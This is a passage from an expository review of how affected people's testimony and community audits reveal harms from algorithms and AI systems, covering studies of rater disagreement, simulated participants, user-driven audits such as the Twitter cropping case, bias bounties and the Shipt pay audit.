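Researchers can say more about whether a group is at higher risk than average if they assume that it files at most $b$ times as many complaints per actual harm as the population as a whole. If the group's complaint rate is $m$ times the average, its true risk is then at least $m/b$ times the average. For example, if $m$ is 1.75 and the group files at most 25% more complaints per harm, its risk is at least $1.75/1.25 = 1.4$ times the average. But if it might file twice as many, the minimum falls to $1.75/2 = 0.875$, which is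 no evidence of extra risk.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried this approach on the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects. They tested whether any group filed more than twice its expected share of the reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. One version of their test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which the database had received by 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk.

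The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Doctors had already published case reports of myocarditis, so the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They also had government figures on how many people of each age and sex had received the vaccine, whereas people outside a company often don't know who its algorithm has assessed. The basic version of the test assumes that reports are independent, which would be false if a news story prompted many young men to report at once.

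### How real harms stay off the record

A harm can also produce too few complaints, and the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two unfair reasons for this in a 2007 book. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) summarises both. Testimonial injustice occurs when people give a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the shared concepts that some of its members need to make sense of their experience. Fricker's best-known example of the second is sexual harassment, which women endured long before it had a name.

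Testimonial injustice can keep a harm out of the statistics. For example, a welfare claimant might report that a program has miscalculated her payments, and the official who takes her call might not log the complaint because he assumes that people like her lie about money. If a group suffers such errors at twice the rate of everyone else, but officials log its complaints half as often, its share of the logged complaints will match its share of claimants, and an analyst who checks the log won't find a disparity.

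Hermeneutical injustice can prevent people from complaining. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite research in which participants were unsure whether some of an algorithm's behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they didn't know how others had experienced it. A delivery driver whose app offers him worse jobs after he has turned a few down may blame bad luck. He is more likely to see a pattern if he compares experiences with other drivers, which is how standpoint theorists expect people to develop new concepts. If he does complain, the form may have no category for his problem.

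A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is harmless. It is not evidence of harm either, since people with nothing to complain about are also silent. Fricker's account gives investigators a reason to ask the people affected, particularly where officials have a record of disbelieving a group, but investigators still have to check the answers.

### Making testimony checkable

Researchers can check testimony by triangulation, which means comparing sources that are unlikely to share the same errors. Wing's team did this by comparing the neighbours' odour ratings with readings from gas monitors. For an algorithm, the sources might be a user's account, the company's records and a test with invented users. Similar reports from two users who have never heard of each other are better evidence than reports from ten who have all read the same online complaint.

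Researchers also have to interpret what people tell them. They usually do this by coding, or attaching labels to passages in the transcripts, and they can ask several readers to code the same passages separately. Suppose two readers each decide that 20 out of 100 passages blame the software, and they agree on 84 of the 100. This sounds impressive, but they would agree on about 68 if they had handed out their labels at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

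$$\kappa = \frac{0.84-0.68}{1-0.68} = 0.5.$$

The readers reached half of the possible agreement beyond chance (a kappa of 0.5), so the researchers should probably define the label more clearly. A high kappa would show that the readers understood the passages the same way, but not that the speakers were right. Readers with the same background may also share a misunderstanding, so it helps if one of them comes from the community.

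In *Centering and collaborating with community knowledge systems*, Shaikh, Jeelani and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure that turns stories into a diagram of causes. They tried it on persistent poverty in Baltimore's Black inner-city communities, over seven sessions with one participant, a community leader and researcher who had conducted hundreds of interviews and focus groups there over several decades.

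1. The team explained its aims to him over several conversations and gave him the chance to withdraw.
2. He wrote up to five vignettes, or short stories, about fictional people who each represented part of the community.
3. A facilitator asked questions to fill in each story, working from social forces such as discrimination through to their effects on people's opportunities. The questions also covered the community's strengths.
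4. Over three sessions, he and the researchers coded the stories together and drew a map of how the factors in them were connected.
5. The researchers searched the academic literature for each connected pair of factors. They added citations where they found support, and extra factors where the literature suggested intermediate steps.

One link connected redlining, the old practice of denying mortgages to Black neighbourhoods, to the schools and jobs in those neighbourhoods today. Drawing this link separately lets a sceptic challenge it without rejecting the whole account.

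The procedure could be useful for studying algorithms. In the health-care case, a map might show long bus journeys leading to missed appointments, then lower spending, a lower score, and no offer of extra care. Patients could supply the first link. Researchers could test the second with insurance records, but they would need access to the algorithm to test the third. They could use the map to decide which records to request.

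The procedure is a weak test of testimony, however. It relied on one person, partly because US federal agencies need special approval to collect information from ten or more people. Shaikh and colleagues chose him carefully, but nobody else from the community wrote stories that might have contradicted his. He also helped to code his own stories, so the coding was not independent. Shaikh and colleagues describe searching the literature for studies that support a link, but they describe no rule for removing a link that studies contradict. Poverty research is so large a field that someone looking for support can find a citation for almost any plausible link.

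Shaikh and colleagues also describe a fear that reading about the community's difficulties would confirm an academic audience's stereotypes. The likely result is what the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls "testimonial smothering", in which speakers leave out whatever they expect their audience to misunderstand. Better coding cannot recover what participants leave out, but researchers can reduce the risk by building trust and giving participants control over the results.

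### Frameworks for building AI

In *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, Gautam, Chandra and colleagues (2025) present LEAF, a framework for using lived experience throughout the development of AI. They suggest that developers hold design workshops with the people concerned before defining the problem, involve communities in labelling the data, use people's accounts of exclusion to refine the design, invite those affected to test the system, and collect reports from them once it is in use. They acknowledge the common criticism that lived experience lacks scientific rigour, and present lived experience as a complement to data-driven methods.

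LEAF usefully lists occasions for asking people, but is less clear about what their answers can establish. In one of its examples, a program graded students' explanations of computer code in a 600-student course and was right 87% of the time. Students who received positive feedback overall were less likely to read the details. Gautam and colleagues conclude that learning suffered because the designers had left out students' experiences. However, the study they cite found the problem by analysing students' behaviour statistically, and didn't compare the program with one that students had helped to design.

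Another example is AMIE, a language model that conducts medical consultations. Its developers trained it partly on simulated conversations based on vignettes, and actors playing patients preferred it to primary care doctors on 24 of 26 measures. Gautam and colleagues describe this as centring the lived experience of patients. But an actor playing someone with chest pain can know what the consultation was like without knowing how it feels to be ill and depend on the answer.

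Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a narrower approach called aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular system can report a problem, an administrator analyses the reports together over time, and certain patterns trigger action. This suits the strengths of testimony better, since people report what happened to them and the administrator works out how widespread the problem is. The administrator could be the company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it or an outside body. The company has the best data and can fix the problem directly, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but it may have little information beyond the reports, so it would struggle to tell whether a harm is widespread or only widely suspected.

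## Whether affected people notice harms that others miss

If the inversion thesis holds for AI systems, members of an affected community should sometimes notice harms that others miss in the same outputs. Researchers can test this by showing both groups the same posts, images or chatbot answers. However, most of their experiments ask people to rate outputs that the researchers have already chosen, so they reveal more about how people judge a possible harm than about who would have found it first.

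### Disagreement and accuracy

Suppose that affected and unaffected people each check the same 100 chatbot answers, of which 50 are harmful. The affected people flag 40 of the harmful answers and 20 of the harmless ones. The unaffected people flag 30 of the harmful answers and 10 of the harmless ones. The affected people catch more harms but also raise more false alarms, and each group judges 70 of the 100 answers correctly.

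Psychologists distinguish a person's ability to tell two things apart from her readiness to say yes. A common measure of the ability is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of harmful answers she flags, $F$ is the share of harmless answers she flags, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Both groups in the example have a $d'$ of about 1.1, so they differ only in how readily they flag. A company that wanted the affected group's results could have told its usual raters to flag anything doubtful.

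To calculate $d'$, researchers need to know which outputs are harmful. They can plant a fault themselves, compare people's answers with independent records, or use safety experts' labels, though the experts may miss the same harms that the study is investigating. For offensive language, the best standard may be the reaction of the people it targets, since whether a post is hurtful depends partly on whether it hurts them. But by that standard the group can't be collectively wrong, so the study tests only how well outsiders predict its reaction.

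### Raters inside and outside the group

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) measure toxicity by the target group's reaction. They recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. For each post, three members of the group and three outsiders judged how toxic it would be to the group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

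Unexpectedly, most disagreements involved outsiders seeing harm where members of the group saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. But in posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. Recognizing what is harmless matters too, because a moderation program trained on oversensitive outsiders' ratings may delete a community's own jokes or the slurs it has reclaimed.

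Some of the 27.5% is probably noise. Individual raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to Cohen's kappa) between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group. A simple model suggests that, with this much agreement between raters, two three-person panels from the same population that rated about 40% of posts toxic would reach different majority verdicts on 18% to 26% of posts. A second panel from the target group would have shown how often panels from the same group disagree. Noise is a poorer explanation for the direction of the disagreement, because the two sides' ratings differed significantly overall.

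In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people, spread roughly evenly across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to rate 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. When asked how harmful they personally found an image, women gave higher scores than men with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Black raters gave higher scores than white raters with a probability of 0.57, the largest ethnic difference. When raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, these probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53. Part of the difference therefore seems to lie in how the images affect people rather than in what they notice. The study probably overstates how much people disagree about typical images, because the researchers favoured images on which trained safety raters had disagreed.

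The DICES dataset contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, report that 104 US raters judged all 350 conversations in one part of it. In 30% of these conversations, Google's safety experts saw a danger that the majority of raters did not. The reverse happened in only 4%. The ratings can't show whether the experts noticed risks that ordinary people overlook or applied the company's rules too strictly.

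*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) combined DICES ratings from 252 people, covering 1,340 conversations. Neither race nor gender made a clear difference alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters had a 20% chance of calling a conversation unsafe if experts had rated it benign and a 53% chance if experts had rated it extreme. Among white raters, the difference was only 11 percentage points. By the experts' standard, Indigenous raters were better at telling mild cases from serious ones. The inversion thesis predicts this sort of result, but it comes from only ten Indigenous raters.

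Dialect offers a different kind of evidence, because a writer usually means something in particular and readers can get it wrong. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) had people label the emotions in posts, including posts in African American Vernacular English. Members of the in-group agreed with one another more than outsiders did on anger (a kappa of 0.71 against 0.50) and disgust (0.48 against at most 0.32), but not on joy (0.50 for both). People can agree and still be wrong, but readers who know a dialect well are likely to agree partly because they understand it. If so, the in-group had an advantage in reading anger and disgust but not joy.

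### How much group membership explains

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, examined three collections of ratings, including DICES and D3CODE. No single characteristic, such as gender or ethnicity, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. That maximum came from D3CODE, whose raters live in several parts of the world. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. In one D3CODE example, most raters thought a post on a historically sensitive topic was inoffensive, but a Japanese rater disagreed.

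These percentages make group differences look smaller than they are. If 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of an equally large group find a post offensive, each group is 12.5 points from the average, so group membership explains $0.125^2/0.25$, or 6.25%, of the variation. Yet a 25-point gap would matter a lot to anyone writing a moderation policy.

The same example shows why one person is a poor guide to a group. If researchers pick one person from each group at random, the two will agree 47% of the time, and 14% of the time their disagreement will run opposite to the one between their groups. Averaging over $n$ raters divides the variance from individual differences by $n$ but does not change the difference between the groups. A company that adds one member of a community to its review panel therefore learns little about what the community thinks, though that person may notice something that everyone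 else has missed.

Other studies differ on whether demographic groups are the right comparison. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that raters' ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of polarised ratings of toxicity and hate speech. *Who and What?* (2026) split its data three ways and looked for characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in every split. The only two that did were the rater's opinions on whether she was fine with seeing the particular post and whether it should be removed. Having been the target of toxic comments also predicted ratings, but only in combination with the rater's view of technology's effect on society.

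Experience may predict judgements better than identity does. *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) found that people's ratings depended partly on whether they had experienced discrimination or had friends or relatives in marginalised groups. Belonging to a marginalised race did not show the pattern found for other characteristics. The finding on friends and relatives supports Tilton's view that outsiders can learn from the people close to them. Political views also matter. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that members of racial minorities were more likely to name racial groups as marginalised in bail decisions, but also that liberals named more groups than conservatives did.

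Comparisons between insiders and outsiders can also hide disagreement among the insiders. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed language, criticises earlier work that compared white raters with everyone else, as if all people of colour reacted to hate speech the same way. Even a large difference between two averages does not show how many people in each group share the average view.

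### A bias that researchers planted

In the experiments in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), the researchers created the bias themselves, so they could check whether participants noticed it. They showed 769 people the training images for a program that reads emotions from faces. In one version, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black, so the program could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. Most participants did not notice the bias.

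The third experiment in Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to spot the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Another version, with happy Black faces and unhappy white ones, had the same statistical flaw, so Black participants don't seem to have been better at detecting biased data in general. They may have recognised a familiar stereotype, or looked harder when the bias could harm their own group.

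This is some of the best evidence for the inversion thesis in AI, and it supports a narrow version of the thesis. To rule out that Black participants were just more suspicious, one would also need to compare how often each group saw bias in the balanced images from the third experiment. People of all races saw the problem more easily when the program made more mistakes with Black faces than with white ones. That suggests users will notice a bad outcome more often than the flawed data that produced it.

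Some affected people may not connect a harmful outcome with software. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021) describes a study of people from marginalised populations, most of whom were unaware of algorithmic unfairness although they had experienced discrimination in their daily lives.

### Language models in place of participants

Recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, so some researchers and companies instead prompt a language model to answer as "a Black woman" or "a person with impaired vision". In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. They asked some participants to answer as themselves and others to imitate a group they did not belong to, then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the first set or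 the second.

When asked what it is like to belong to a group in America, the models playing a person with impaired vision sounded more like outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The figure was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The researchers think this happens because online text rarely identifies its author's group. When a text does mention a group, an outsider may well have written it.

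The models also gave less varied answers than real members of the groups did. GPT-4's 100 answers typically covered only three of the five possible positions on a question. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its word choices more random, made the answers nonsensical before they became as varied as people's. Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought answers closer to those of real Black participants, but differences remained.

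However, the researchers found no such misportrayal when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase something positively. They consider simulated raters acceptable for some labelling jobs that would otherwise cost too much. The four models are from 2023 and are now badly out of date. The researchers expected the problems to last as long as developers trained models to predict online text, and made no claim about other kinds of training.

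Newer models still predict group judgements rather poorly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prompted nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, to predict how raters would judge a text. Without information about the raters, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual group judgements was 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. It rose to 0.30 when the prompts included each rater's demographic details and asked for reasoning about those details. The added information made almost no difference to accuracy for individual raters.

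Simulated participants cost little, and using them spares people from reading distressing material. They can also suggest possible harms, although Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson got answers at least as varied by giving models random personalities instead of demographic identities. A model can repeat complaints that people have already written down, but it would have no record of how a benefits program introduced next month affected claimants.

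### Complaints from Reddit

Social media posts do contain new information about AI harms. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and pick out about 575,000 that described harms or worries involving AI. The model summarised these posts, extracted their topics and merged the topics into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The researchers did not give it an existing list of AI harms.

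They then compared the result with the AI Risk Repository, an expert list from MIT with 24 categories. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of these and partly covered eight. It missed three, including the concentration of power, because few people post about such things. It also contained more specific harms that the expert list lacked:

- pay algorithms that delivery drivers called manipulative
- employers who impose AI tools and leave their staff to make them work
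- grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion

About 8,500 posts described such grief. They surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The surges were visible within days, much sooner than researchers could have organised interviews.

The filter was less reliable than its headline figures suggest. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that it had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Thirty-five of the accepted posts described AI harms, a precision of 0.70, so perhaps 170,000 of the 575,000 posts in the collection do not belong there. They report that the filter caught 97% of relevant posts, but this figure weights the two samples equally, although the filter rejected far more posts than it accepted. It wrongly rejected one of the 50 rejected posts they checked. At that rate, it would have missed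 about 100,000 relevant posts among the roughly five million it rejected, and caught closer to 80% of all relevant posts. That estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single post.

A larger problem, which Rowe and colleagues acknowledge, is that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the list probably underrepresents harms to older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. Over 70% of the posts concerned harm to the person posting, so the collection misses most harms that people can't see, such as a low score in a hospital's ranking. The collection is useful for finding problems to investigate, but it can't test the inversion thesis because it doesn't compare what different groups noticed.

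### Replacing bias with position

When insiders and outsiders disagree about whether a post is toxic, a model that learns to label posts will agree with one side more than the other. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that "bias" is the wrong word for this kind of slant because it means deviation from a standard. Loan decisions can be judged against a standard, such as anti-discrimination law, but nothing comparable exists for a poem or a conversation about politics. They cite a review of 189 papers on bias in language models and similar AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of bias.

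Murray-Rust and colleagues propose asking what position a model's output reflects, using the idea of positionality from feminist epistemology and standpoint theory. Developers build up a model's position in layers by choosing the training text, hiring raters, writing the instructions and designing the product around it. The user adds another layer in conversation. For each layer, Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish between its makers' position, the behaviour they intended and the behaviour that resulted. For example, the filter for C4, a collection of web text for training models, was meant to remove harmful material, but it also removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

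For evaluation, this would mean reporting whose judgements a model matches. Suvarna and colleagues found that existing moderation tools averaged 63.6% accuracy when measured against the target group's ratings. An evaluator who followed the proposal would report a model's agreement with the target group separately from its agreement with outsiders, and would preserve disagreements within each group instead of averaging them. She would also test the finished product, not just the bare model. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research in which the framing around a question explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political test.

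They anticipate the objection that a concept developed by and for marginalised people should not be used to describe corporate products. They reply that standpoint theorists used the concept to explain why listeners give some speakers too little credit, and that it can also explain why users give language models too much credit. They also accept that a model has no lived experience and can't be held accountable for its output. In standpoint theory's terms, a model could therefore have something like a social location but not a standpoint, which takes critical effort to achieve.

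The proposal is sensible for matters of judgement, but developers could misuse it. If a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in a dialect, that is an error, and calling it a "position" would make it sound like a legitimate difference of opinion. Murray-Rust and colleagues keep the word "bias" for decisions with an external standard, and evaluators could likewise use it for factual answers.

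### A fairer comparison

A stronger test of the inversion thesis would have affected and unaffected people search the same system for harms. For a chatbot that advises people on disability benefits, researchers might recruit disabled claimants and people who have never claimed. Both groups would need equal time, pay and training, and similar education and technical skill, since any of these could explain a difference in what they found. The researchers would plant some faults that hurt claimants and some that hurt other users. They would also include correct answers that look suspicious, to measure false alarms.

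Half of the claimants would first meet to compare experiences, while the other half spent the same time discussing something unrelated. If claimants did better than outsiders even without comparing experiences, their social location would be enough to help them. If they did better only after comparing experiences, that would support the view that people have to achieve a standpoint. Some outsiders could read claimants' accounts beforehand, to test how much of the advantage claimants can pass on.

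The judges must not know who found what. A phrase like "when I applied" would reveal that an auditor had applied for benefits, so an editor would first rewrite all the findings in the same style. The judges would then try to reproduce each fault and check it against the benefit rules, using criteria the researchers had set in advance. If an auditor reported that an answer was insulting, a new panel of claimants could judge that finding.

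The study would need about 250 auditors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups about as big as the one between Black and white raters of AI images.

A group can be useful by finding faults that others miss, even if it finds no more faults overall, so counting each group's findings would not be enough. Suppose twenty claimants find 30 faults and twenty other auditors also find 30, with 15 faults on both lists. Together the two groups have found 45 faults, while forty auditors who had never been claimants might have found only 35.

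## Audits carried out by affected users and communities

In a community audit, members of an affected community choose the questions, do the testing or judge the results. Americans were doing something similar decades before there were algorithms to audit. In most experiments on who notices harm, by contrast, researchers choose the outputs and participants rate them.

### Community self-surveys

In the 1940s and 1950s, civic organisations in the United States worked with researchers to measure racial discrimination in their communities. In these community self-surveys, residents organised the study and interviewed people in person or by telephone, with training and support from researchers. Vecchione and colleagues explain that these groups had to rely on persuasion because civil rights laws did not yet protect the people facing discrimination. Some groups discussed the results with the organisations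 they had studied. A 1951 manual for self-surveys argued that people find knowledge more authentic when they have gathered it themselves, and that this leads them to act. That is a good reason to involve residents, but it doesn't make their findings more accurate.

Interviews record what people say happened to them. Large-scale tests that checked for housing discrimination directly began in the 1970s, when the US Department of Housing and Urban Development worked with community groups and local researchers to send people out to look for homes. The tests showed that discrimination against Black tenants and buyers was common across the country, and they influenced federal policy.

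These partnerships then became rarer because they cost a lot, universities gave academics little credit for them, and social scientists came to expect tighter statistical control. Two testers of the same age and appearance may still behave differently in front of a landlord. Researchers therefore turned to sending fictitious applications that differed only in details such as the applicant's name. In one well-known study, a few researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements this way.

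The newer method is more rigorous but covers less of the process. Most of the more than 100 such studies of racial discrimination in hiring stopped at the invitation to interview, and only 13 went as far as the job offer. A review of these studies found substantial further discrimination after the invitation. Algorithm audits that use fake user accounts derive from this method and are also rigorous but narrow in scope.

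### Starting from one odd result

Users sometimes test a system without having planned any research. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) coined the term in the title to describe how people detect, understand and question a system's harmful behaviour while using it in daily life. Somebody sees an odd result and tells others, who suggest explanations and try the system themselves. The company sometimes makes a change in response, but many of these audits end before that happens.

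In September 2020, PhD student Colin Madland posted a picture on Twitter to show that the video-call program Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's software cropped the preview so that only Madland, who has lighter skin, was visible. Other users then posted tall images with Barack Obama at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other, so that the cropped preview could show only one of them. It showed McConnell whether he was at the top or the bottom. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

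Some users pointed out that Obama and McConnell differ in more than skin colour. They proposed lightening Obama's face and darkening McConnell's, or checking whether smiles, glasses or contrast made the difference. One user wrote a program to post pairs of faces systematically. These were reasonable experimental methods, and they were needed because you learn little more from posting the same two photographs a hundred times than from posting them once. The users' efforts later prompted researchers to run a proper statistical analysis, which measured racial and gender disparities in the cropping.

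Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases like this one. In another, an engineer noticed that Google Translate turned "condolences" in Persian into "congratulations" in English when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. They also describe a company team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

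The word "everyday" is a little misleading because, going by Shen and colleagues' descriptions, a researcher, programmer or technology entrepreneur started nine of the 15 audits. Joy Buolamwini was already working with facial analysis software when it failed to detect her face, and she went on to lead *Gender Shades*. Latanya Sweeney, a professor, found an advert linking her name to an arrest record and then formally audited Google's adverts. These cases are good evidence for combining personal experience with technical skill, but weaker evidence about what people can do without that skill.

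The first person to notice a disparity also did not always belong to the group that was treated worse. Madland noticed the problem with the preview, but it was his colleague who disappeared from it. In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although she had a better credit score and they filed joint tax returns. Either of them could have noticed the difference because a married couple can compare their limits, whereas a woman living alone would have had only her own limit to look at.

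Shen and colleagues began with famous cases they already knew and searched news and social media for others. Their collection therefore can't show how often users report a harm and nobody follows up.

### Evidence and attention

Li, Kingsley and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets about four user-driven audits for *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). Two were the Twitter and Apple Card cases. The third concerned ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labelled people's photographs using a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of images. The project's creators meant the often offensive labels to expose the bias in the data. The fourth concerned Portrait AI, an app that redrew selfies as old European paintings and tended to make people of colour look white.

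Li and colleagues sorted 1,800 tweets by hand according to what each contributed, then trained a program to sort the rest. The table leaves out two smaller categories, tweets that proposed explanations and tweets that put the audit in a wider context.

| Case | Tweets | Gave evidence | Spread the news | Mainly reacted emotionally | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 11,323 | 10% | 5% | 69% | Twitter apologised and later removed the cropping software |
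| ImageNet Roulette | 2,813 | 52% | 31% | 13% | About 600,000 images came out of ImageNet |
| Portrait AI | 1,440 | 73% | 18% | 8% | The app's description gained an apology |
| Apple Card | 2,408 | 4% | 85% | 0.3% | New York's financial regulator investigated |

In the Twitter case, 94% of the 10,160 participants posted only once, and seven of the ten most prolific had a research or technical background. Li and colleagues think the brief contributions still mattered because together they attracted journalists' attention.

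Portrait AI's users posted the largest share of evidence and achieved the least. The Apple Card tweets contained hardly any evidence, yet the regulator announced an investigation two days after Hansson's first post. Hansson was well known, as were others who joined in, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Four high-profile cases aren't enough to separate the effect of celebrity from that of press coverage or the seriousness of the complaint. Many of the Portrait AI tweets also count as evidence only in a loose sense, since people often shared their portraits without meaning to audit anything. Still, the comparison gives little reason to think that better evidence brings a faster response.

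The tweets about the Apple Card could not settle whether its users were right, because couples with equal limits had no reason to post and nobody outside the bank could see how it had set the limits. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, said it did not consider gender. About a year and a half later, the regulator reported no unlawful discrimination and blamed the trouble on a badly managed launch. A technology journalist objected that the regulator's methods fell well short of a modern algorithm audit.

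### Tools for auditors without technical training

A user who suspects a pattern may need to check thousands of outputs to confirm it. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) introduced IndieLabel, a program meant to reduce this work. The test case was Perspective API, a widely used system that scores how toxic a comment is. An auditor rates a few comments. IndieLabel uses her ratings and those of many other people to predict how she would rate the rest, then shows her the topics on which she and Perspective probably disagree. She looks through the examples and writes a report. Lam told Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, that she wanted to see whether people without technical training could make claims broad enough to get developers' attention.

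Seventeen people without technical training tried the method. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, which is a useful check on it. They also raised less familiar problems, namely that Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and penalised slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed.

IndieLabel may wrongly predict an auditor's opinion of a comment she hasn't read, and so show a disagreement with Perspective that doesn't exist. The risk is greatest for people whose views differ from those of the raters in the data, and their audits might also add the most. An auditor can guard against this error by reading the comments before she puts them in a report.

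WeAudit is a platform for auditing image generators. Developers often can't act on a complaint that says only that an image is offensive, so WeAudit guides users through documenting a harm they have found, lets them discuss it with one another, and turns the result into a report for the developers.

Newer tools use AI for part of the work. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which one AI agent proposes prompts to try, another points out possible failures in the answers, and a third drafts the report. A fourth combines the findings from many sessions for the developers. This could save auditors a great deal of time, but auditors who work through an agent's suggestions may never try the ideas that only they would have had, which are the reason for involving them. Designers could reduce this risk by showing the suggestions only after auditors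 have searched on their own.

### Bias bounties and public red-teaming

Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws. In 2021 Twitter applied the idea to bias, holding the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty at the DEF CON hacker convention. It published the code of its image-cropping software and invited people to submit evidence of harm. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won by altering computer-generated faces and showing that the software ranked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned versions higher. His entry revealed biases that had not come up in the earlier dispute over how the software cropped photos of Obama and McConnell, but it relied on technical skill rather than the experience of being cropped out of a picture. Twitter also risked little by inviting criticism, because it had announced the software's removal months earlier.

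Queer in AI, an organisation of queer people who work in the field, asked its community what it thought of bounties and published the answers in *Bound by the Bounty* (2023). Participants in its workshop questioned who owns a bounty, what it rewards and whether it works. The paper recommends that communities own the bounties and help design systems. The objection about ownership is hard to answer as long as the company picks the system, writes the scoring rules and decides what to do with the entries. A bounty run this way can still find real faults, as one did through Kulynych's entry, but it gives the affected community no more control than any other contestant.

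Public red-teaming, in which volunteers try to make a system misbehave, has similar limits. At DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from eight companies. AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* lists this event and one in Tulsa, Oklahoma, among several recent public tests. Such events can gather many examples quickly. But the public is not the same as the affected community, and organisers who set the challenges have already decided which harms count. The results also cannot show how often ordinary users encounter a fault, because the volunteers are trying to cause one.

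Some companies also collect reports year-round. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) mentions that OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, were starting to give users ways inside their products to report harmful outputs.

### The pay of Shipt's workers

Unlike most users, workers who suspect that an app is underpaying them have a daily record of how it affected them. In 2020 the US grocery delivery company Shipt began replacing a pay formula its workers knew ($5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value) with one it did not disclose. Willy Solis, a Shipt worker and organiser, was collecting screenshots of his colleagues' pay. With Dan Calacci, a researcher at MIT, he developed a tool that let workers text in their screenshots and compare their pay with what they would have earned under the old formula.

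More than 200 Shipt workers contributed pay records, and about 40% of them were earning less after the change. No worker could have established this alone, because one person's pay goes up and down with the orders she accepts. An average could also have hidden the cuts, since the other workers were earning the same or more. The audit was unusually convincing because the earlier pay formula was known and showed what each order would have paid before the change. The 40% figure is less reliable as an estimate for Shipt's whole workforce, because people who suspected a cut had more reason to send their records. The organisers took the results to the press.

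### Sixteen queer auditors and four imagined systems

In December 2025, Queer in AI held an audit of its own at EurIPS, an AI conference in Copenhagen. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, report that 16 queer participants worked in four groups for 90 minutes, of which they had 30 for the analysis itself. Each group received a description of one system:

- a therapy chatbot for queer young people, trained on transcripts of sessions with therapists
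- a free chatbot that chooses adverts based on what users tell it about their identity, relationships and mental health
- a program that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media
- a project that pays workers to label hateful content so that moderation programs can learn from it

The groups sorted the harms they expected into four categories originally devised for risks to children online. Content harms come from what a system produces or removes. Conduct harms come from behaviour it enables among its users or operators. Contact harms come from the connections it makes or breaks between people, for instance by revealing someone's sexuality to her acquaintances. Contract harms come from the terms on which people use the system or work on it.

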